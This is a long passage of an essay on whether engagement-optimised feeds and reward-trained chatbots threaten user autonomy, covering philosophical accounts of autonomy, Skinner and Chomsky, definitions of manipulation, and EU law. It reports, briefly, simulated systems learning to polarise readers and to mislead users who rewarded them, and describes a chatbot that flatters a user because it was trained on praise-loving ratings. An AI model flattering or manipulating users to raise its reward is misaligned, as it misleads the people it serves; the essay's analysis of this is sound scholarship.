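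Research on nudges also supports the sceptics. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges fell to 0.04 standard deviations after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Their own program had an effect of 1.16 in the laboratory, nearly 30 times as large. The comparison is rough because the tasks are so different, but it is a reason not to use laboratory results to estimate what companies can do.

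Critics can answer that a small average may hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved by 1.5 standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average change would be 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could detect. On a platform with 100 million users, 2% is two million people. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to single out a vulnerable 2%. Even in the simple task with two options, some people followed the program almost completely while others hardly did.

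The same average could also mean that everyone moved by a trivial amount, so critics need evidence that a strongly affected group exists. Studies of feeds have so far provided little. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of users they had planned to compare, and Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test such differences reliably. Researchers could measure the spread of attitudes as well as the average. In the example with 2% of users, the standard deviation would grow by about 2% if the shifts were unrelated to people's earlier views. A trial with tens of thousands of participants might just detect that. Following the heaviest users for a year or more would be a more sensitive test, but researchers would need a comparison group, since people who are already lonely or angry may use these systems more.

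## Autonomy and the arguments that these systems threaten it

Critics who say that reward-trained systems threaten autonomy are making a claim about the kind of influence these systems have, as well as its size. A good argument can change someone's mind completely without violating their autonomy, while a trick can violate it even if it wastes only a minute of their time. The critics therefore need an account of what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about that.

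Three cases help to compare the accounts. Maya hires a coach to message her every morning until she goes for a run. Tom uses a video feed that engineers have tuned to maximise clicks, and he often watches until one in the morning. Leila asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café. Its developers trained it on ratings from users who like praise, so it tells her the plan is excellent.

### What it takes to govern oneself

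The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want, which is a second-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College quote his 1971 example of an unwilling addict, who takes the drug although he wants not to be moved by his desire for it. On Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, emphasised the capacity to reflect on one's motives and revise them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he also treated autonomy as a general condition of a person, whereas freedom concerns particular acts.

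Maya may resent the message on a wet morning, but she hired the coach so that she would act on her desire to run. Tom's case depends on whether he minds. If he wishes he had gone to bed, the feed has helped lead him to act on the wrong desire, but if he is content, he is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on strict versions of this view, it doesn't matter how people came by their higher-order attitudes or whether those attitudes are well informed. Leila is happy to act on her new confidence, so she is autonomous too. The view's main weakness is that a system could meet its conditions for autonomy by changing what users want to want.

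Other philosophers ask whether a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Tom is still weighing reasons if he closes the app early whenever he has a morning shift, but not if he would keep watching with a train to catch at five. Maya would stop running if she sprained her ankle, so her motive responds to at least some reasons. Leila is harder to classify. She would drop her plan if she knew that cafés on that street keep failing, but the chatbot hasn't mentioned it. If autonomy requires awareness of the reasons that actually apply, the chatbot's flattery has impaired hers. The philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele require only that people can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs, which Leila can do even with false beliefs.

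The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that autonomous people are part-authors of their own lives. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists Raz's three conditions: the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrated the need for options with a man stuck in a pit, who has only trivial choices. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* points out that the man lacks autonomy even if he fell in by accident. Tom has plenty of options and Maya can dismiss her coach, so on Raz's account the feed and the chatbot threaten autonomy mainly if their influence is manipulation, which still has to be defined.

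Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, and that bad options don't matter to its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that both claims are too strong. If Raz was right, a regulator could remove worthless videos without taking any valuable autonomy from Tom. Otherwise, removing them might take some, even if Tom slept better.

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy, which emphasise how other people and social conditions support or damage self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as insignificant. She seems autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Many feminists resist that conclusion, and some therefore hold that autonomy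 also requires self-respect. Andrea Westlund holds that it requires being answerable to others for one's commitments.

On these accounts, a feed could harm its users without their noticing. If a teenager clicks on beauty videos, the software may show her hundreds of them, until she accepts their standards and dislikes her own face. Leila's chatbot, by contrast, raises her opinion of herself. But if she discusses the café only with the chatbot, she never has to answer anyone who doubts the plan.

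Maya's arrangement is acceptable on all these accounts. She chose the aim, she knows what the coach is doing and she can end it.

### Skinner's case against autonomy

Some philosophers hold that nobody is self-governing if causes outside their control fully explain what they do. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, B. F. Skinner started from a similar thought and drew a practical conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

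1. A person's genes and environment produce everything the person does.
2. When we seem to leave people to decide for themselves, we only hand control to other parts of their environment.
3. So nobody can choose between control and freedom, only between kinds of control.
4. We should therefore design controls that work well and involve little punishment, and judge them by whether they help our culture to survive.

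Skinner thought people believed in an "autonomous man" only because they did not yet know the real causes of behaviour. *Agents versus Agency*, by the education-technology writer Audrey Watters, quotes him as writing that this inner man's "existence depends on our ignorance". He also thought that defenders of freedom accept persuasion only because it is a weak form of control. The company behind Tom's feed could use the same reasoning to argue that if its software didn't fill his evening, television schedulers, advertisers and friends would.

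Noam Chomsky replied in "The Case Against B. F. Skinner", published in The New York Review of Books in 1971. He complained that Skinner offered no evidence for the first step. Everyone knows that the chance of someone going to the beach depends on the temperature, but Chomsky argued that Skinner's science could predict little beyond that. He added that researchers might one day find that people's choices suit their circumstances without being determined by them, and that Skinner could not rule this out in advance just by calling it unscientific.

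Chomsky then criticised Skinner's description of persuasion as pointing to stimuli associated with good consequences. If persuasion involved only that, Chomsky argued, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps shuffled, or with some of them replaced by descriptions of pleasant things. A doctor's warning about smoking works on a rational patient because the conclusion follows from the evidence. Skinner also said that we change what people say, not their opinions. Taken literally, this implies that someone who repeats under threat of torture that the earth stands still has changed their opinion.

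The point about persuasion is the best in the essay, and it holds even if every human act has a cause. If physics determines how one patient responds to a doctor and another to a hypnotist, the first would still have ignored the doctor's warning had the evidence been poor, whereas the second would have obeyed the hypnotist anyway. In his second step, Skinner calls both "control", and so leaves out the difference that matters to self-government. A defender of Skinner could say that the first patient's past taught her to tell good evidence from bad. That may be true, but an influence that appeals to the judgement she acquired still differs from one that bypasses it.

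Chomsky was less fair about politics. He argued that Skinner's scheme would allow a concentration camp so full of spies that nobody broke a rule and nobody had to be punished. But Skinner counted threats as unpleasant controls and wanted fewer of them, so he could object to the camp. In another of Chomsky's examples, good jobs go only to people who say what the authorities approve of, and everyone else goes without. This is harder for Skinner to answer, because his preference for reward over punishment gives him little reason to object. It is also closer to what an app does, since apps steer people mostly with things they like.

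Watters notes that some people now dismiss critics of technology companies by arguing that behaviourism was refuted decades ago, and that if Skinner was wrong about control, so are the critics. That doesn't follow. Skinner could be wrong that nobody is self-governing, and companies could still have found ways to get round people's judgement; the critics' case depends on both being true.

### The modern argument in four premises

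The current argument does not depend on Skinner's theory of learning. Its premises are:

1. The system selects what people meet by its effect on a measured response.
2. It can raise that response without offering people reasons.
3. Influence that bypasses people's judgement impairs their autonomy.
4. Optimisation will find such influence where it pays.

If all four premises are true, these systems will impair autonomy wherever bypassing people's judgement increases the system's reward. But there is a gap between the second premise and the third. An alarm clock gives no reason to get up, yet it doesn't bypass anyone's judgement, because the person can hear it and decide. A feed that puts a friend's wedding photos first doesn't bypass judgement either. Critics therefore have to show that software bypasses people's judgement, not only that it influences them without argument.

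### Selecting what people meet

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes video recommenders, games and fitness trackers as agents whose reward depends on what the user does. Such an agent can coerce users, for instance by making them watch an advertisement before a video, or deceive them, for instance with a misleading headline. It can also trade with users by offering something they want in return for a click, or nudge them by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts.

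Trading gives the usual defence of recommenders. Nobody can look through a million videos, so software that removes the worst of them widens what a person can realistically choose. A user might discover Georgian choral singing, which they would never have searched for. A good librarian also notices which books people finish and orders more like them, so selecting things by people's responses is not objectionable in itself.

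Wall gives a reason to doubt that more options always mean more autonomy. Some options are so enticing that people can tell in advance they will regret having them. The sirens in the *Odyssey*, whose song nobody could resist, are an extreme example. Adding such an option gives people more choice but may make it harder for them to carry out their plans. Wall also thinks people have an interest in meeting new options that might change those plans, so temptation alone doesn't show that an option reduces autonomy. The feed's effect on Tom's autonomy depends on whether it introduces him to things he is glad to know about or just makes it harder for him to go to bed.

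Some critics object to prediction itself. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy uses the term "data behaviourism" for predicting what people will want and do from data alone, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. Such prediction is close to the evidence claim, that what people do is sufficient evidence of what they want. The political scientist José Marichal argues in *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?* (2026), a passage from a 2025 book, that algorithms interfere with people's ends by anticipating their desires, perhaps before they know those desires themselves.

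A waiter who correctly guesses a regular customer's order limits her autonomy only if he acts on the guess in a way that restricts her, for example by no longer bringing the menu. She will then keep ordering the same dish, and he will take this as proof that he was right. Rouvroy and Marichal's argument is stronger against systems that use their predictions to decide what people see, because people then have less chance to find out that they want something else.

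### Influence without reasons

A click shows that something was attractive enough to click on, but not why. Burr and colleagues think that this makes it hard for an agent that learns from clicks to learn what people really want, and that the agent may end up exploiting their weaknesses instead of offering them worthwhile trades.

One reply to these arguments is that people can have reasons that the software has no information about. Many of LinkedIn's users may have a good reason to visit, and Hackenburg's most persuasive chatbots gave people factual claims that they could take as reasons.

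The premise is only that a system can raise the response without offering reasons, which is hard to deny. Mixed cases are more interesting. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, report that when Uber drivers tried to log off, the app reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal. A driver who needs that exact sum for the rent has learned something useful. Another driver may just dislike stopping short of a round number, and so work an extra hour that he would rather have spent at home. Both drivers get the same message, and the company records the same extra hour for each.

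### Manipulation and nudging

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion offers reasons openly, and coercion is usually open too, because it works by removing the alternatives. Manipulation is hidden, so people who discover it feel tricked. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone without their knowledge.

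Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy in two ways. It can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, or to act for reasons that aren't really their own. The harm occurs even if the manipulator means well and succeeds. Suppose Maya wants to run more, and an app secretly arranges her day so that she does. She gets what she wanted, but she no longer understands why she does what she does. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could justify manipulation, for example if it were the only way to save someone's life.

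Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, offer the best-known defence of influence that doesn't rely on reasons. People's choices depend on how someone has arranged the options. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so its manager can't avoid influencing what people eat and may as well put the fruit there. The argument resembles Skinner's third step, but Thaler and Sunstein don't deny that people can govern themselves.

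The defence is right that the manager has to choose some arrangement, but that doesn't justify every arrangement. The manager can still avoid hiding the purpose of the arrangement or watching each customer for signs of weakness. Susser and colleagues accept nutrition labels, which help people to think, but regard placing fruit at eye level as plausibly manipulative because it works without people noticing. Burr and colleagues add that a nudge can support autonomy when someone has conflicting goals, as when a fitness tracker reminds its owner to get up and walk.

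The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that software changes the problem, and used the term "hypernudge" for the result. A hypernudge is like a cafeteria that rearranges its shelves for each customer after learning what that customer grabs when tired. As an example of what companies can learn, Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

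Personalisation doesn't have to be covert, however. Maya's coach also learns which messages get her out of bed, and she would think less of a coach who didn't. Yeung's argument is strongest when the adjustments are frequent and each person sees something different, because people then can't work out what the software is doing by comparing what they see.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. In their example, Cordula uses an app, Breakthrough, that reminds her of her goals, points out where social expectations have shaped them and prompts her to reconsider. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and approves of the change. Klenk and Hancock say she responds well to reasons, but the app still seems to have manipulated her.

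The example is not very convincing. Breakthrough openly does what Cordula asked it to do, so on Susser's definition it may not be manipulating her at all. The example may make readers uneasy only because they suspect she has made a bad choice, and a bad choice can still be autonomous. Klenk and Hancock's practical conclusion is more persuasive. They say researchers who find manipulative features in an app can't infer from this alone that its users have lost autonomy, and have to test whether they have.

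Susser's definition also raises a difficulty because it requires manipulators to intend to influence people covertly. If an engineer rewards software for clicks, the software might learn to show weight-loss videos to people who have just posted about a break-up. The engineer never thought of this, and the software may have no intentions in the relevant sense. Whether anyone intended it makes little difference to the user. Critics who want their argument to cover RL should either drop the requirement or apply it to the company once it has noticed the pattern and done nothing about it.

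### What optimisation finds

Simulations support the fourth premise. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program learned to polarise readers because this raised clicks, and the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to mislead users who rewarded it for doing so. Neither team instructed its software to do this.

Burr and colleagues describe how small effects could grow through positive feedback, in which each change strengthens its own cause. For example, watching one video may increase the urge to watch another. If the chance of continuing after each video rises from 80% to 90%, the average session doubles from five videos to ten. A search engine that answers a question creates negative feedback, because the user leaves once they have the answer. AIhub's summary of their work, *AI and human autonomy* (2020), suggests that negative feedback might reduce the risk of compulsive use. A feed could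 work like this if its reward stopped growing once someone had found what they came for, but the designers would have to know what that was.

This premise depends heavily on the words "where it pays", because bypassing people's judgement often brings no benefit. LinkedIn's software got more visits with fewer notifications, and training Meta's twelfth chatbot too hard for predicted engagement made people use it less. Companies also have reputations to protect, and their engineers can add penalties or tests that rule out certain tactics. Trials on real users have mostly found that effects on what people believe are small on average.

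The argument supports a narrower conclusion than critics of these systems usually want. Training a system to elicit a measured response rewards it for getting that response, whether it informs people or bypasses their judgement, so it will use whichever works better. The danger is greatest where people's judgement makes the response less likely and they are unlikely to notice or leave. These conditions fit a lonely person using a flattering chatbot better than they fit most people looking at a notification.

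### Behaviour modification as power

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff is more concerned with who holds this power than with any single influence. In her account, companies record what people do, use the records to predict and shape what they will do next, and make money from the predictions. Watters describes the result as "a futures market for human behavior". She adds that Skinner at least hoped behavioural engineering would build a better society, whereas these companies use it for profit. Hafermalz notes in *Book Review* that Zuboff calls the outlook behind this power "instrumentarian".

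Zuboff emphasises power, which the four premises leave out. Suppose a company could shift the views of a town's voters but never did. It would not have bypassed any voter's judgement, but the voters would depend on its restraint, and many people would think that this alone made them less free. However, Zuboff's argument depends on the control claim being true on a large scale. If companies can only change how long people scroll, they still have power, but it is much less frightening.

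The technology critic Evgeny Morozov makes a different objection in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a review of Zuboff's book. He accepts that she has shown why companies that depend on advertising want ever more data. But he says she has no general account of how digital companies create value, so she can't support her assumption that surveillance capitalism is the worst kind of information capitalism. He also says the book offers little concrete agenda.

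Morozov's objection implies that getting rid of advertising would not fully solve the problem. A language-learning app that charges a monthly fee instead of showing advertisements still has a reason to reward its software for daily use, because people cancel apps they have stopped opening. It has less need to sell predictions about its users, which would weaken Zuboff's complaint about data but not the complaint about training on engagement.

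Critics make a similar argument about schools. Knox, Williamson and Bayne use the term "machine behaviourism" for educational systems that combine machine learning with ideas from radical behaviourism and behavioural economics. They argue that such systems seem to work against students' autonomy by steering them towards aims set in advance. Hildebrandt (2017), in *Learning as a Machine*, also finds behaviourist assumptions in learning analytics, the use of data about students to guide their education. She recommends collecting less data and letting students see the profiles that software builds of them, partly so they can contest the profiles.

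Teachers have always set aims in advance, though, and children who learn fractions because the curriculum requires it usually end up with more control over their lives. The charge is more serious if software rewards correct answers without ever leading the student to understand them, or if nobody can challenge its assessments. Suppose a program classifies a girl as weak at algebra based on her clicks and stops offering it to her. She could argue with a teacher who said this, but she may never find out that the program has done it. Hildebrandt's proposal would let her see the classification and ask for another chance.

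### Consent, user control and the right to leave

Maya's consent makes her coach's nagging acceptable, but consent may not do the same for feeds and chatbots. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, points out that people usually get a take-it-or-leave-it choice and so don't give properly informed consent. Susser and colleagues, following Yeung, say that privacy notices aren't enough, because to resist manipulation people would have to know who is trying to influence them, how and why.

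When Tom accepts a "personalised experience" from software that keeps learning, the software hasn't yet learned how it will personalise his feed, so even an honest company can't tell him what he is agreeing to. It could, however, tell him what the software is rewarded for. A short, true statement such as "We choose videos to keep you watching" would let him interpret what he sees. It would also help if the company asked him again after a few months and showed him what had changed.

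User control goes further, because people can correct a system after seeing what it does. Tom could set a bedtime, ask for fewer videos about celebrities or tell the app that he wants to learn to cook. Some useful controls work by limiting later choices. Wall argues that people have an autonomy-based interest in being able to restrict their own future options, as they do when they marry. A lock that Tom sets at noon and can't undo at midnight takes away an option but helps him live as he intends. He should be able to change it the next day, to be sure that it serves him and not just what he wanted at noon.

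A control only helps if it changes what the software optimizes. If Tom's request for cooking videos changes the topic but the reward is still viewing time, the software will select the cooking videos that keep him watching longest. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. That choice is real, but Gauthier's experiment on X suggests that it may do little for people who already follow accounts the algorithm introduced.

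Varshney suggests using a questionnaire from self-determination theory to test how well recommender systems respect autonomy. The questionnaire asks people how far they act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist outside pressure. A system's rating would be the average of many users' answers. This would be better than measuring clicks alone, but like any measure of how autonomous people feel, it could give high ratings to software that hides its influence.

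The most popular answer to the argument that these systems threaten autonomy is that users can leave. Burr and colleagues note that users can usually walk away from a recommender, and that this rarely serves the software's goal, so a company has to give people a reason to stay, though not necessarily a strong one. Suppose a woman gets 5 units of benefit a week from friends and clubs she can reach only on one platform. Its feed could do her almost 5 units of harm before she would be better off leaving. If her friends could receive her messages from another service, and she could get 4 of those units there, she would leave once the harm passed 1. Rules that let people take their contacts with them would therefore protect even those who stay, because the company would have to limit the harm to keep them.

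Leaving can also be hard enough to raise doubts about consent. Burr and colleagues describe a German antitrust case about whether Facebook had used its popularity to make people accept its data terms. Regulators considered whether exploiting the fear of social isolation was a form of extortion, or whether users remained free to refuse. Leila, by contrast, could switch from her flattering chatbot to another one in a minute, but she has no reason to because she doesn't know that she is missing anything. The right to leave therefore protects her less than it would against a harm she could see.

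### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative systems outright. The main ban applies when all of the following are true:

- The system uses techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
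- The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it has no separate test about informed decisions.

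The main ban requires some harm beyond the loss of an informed choice. Susser and colleagues would say that an app that secretly tricked Maya into healthy exercise violated her autonomy, but the Act would not forbid it. Tom's late nights probably fall short as well, unless they make him ill or lead to him losing his job. Leila has a better case if the chatbot's praise leads her to lose her savings. She would still have to show that the praise was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, when the developers may only have rewarded the chatbot for good ratings. The word "effect" in the second condition helps her, because nobody needs to have intended to distort her decision, but the word "purposefully" in the first may not help her.

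Proving what somebody would otherwise have done is also difficult. Suppose a lender's software times its offers for moments when people are anxious, and 12 in 100 take the loan instead of 10. A randomised trial can show that the timing produced two extra loans. It can't show which two of the 12 borrowers would have refused at a calmer moment, and all 12 may sincerely say that they decided for themselves. The Act refers to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might be able to rely on the trial without identifying those two borrowers, although the lender is most likely to be the one that ran it.

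The Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold for online platforms because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. It prohibits them from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This fits the philosophers' complaint better, since an impaired decision is enough to break the rule. The rule clearly applies to a hidden cancel button, but less clearly to the order in which a feed shows its videos, which is where the software does most of its learning.
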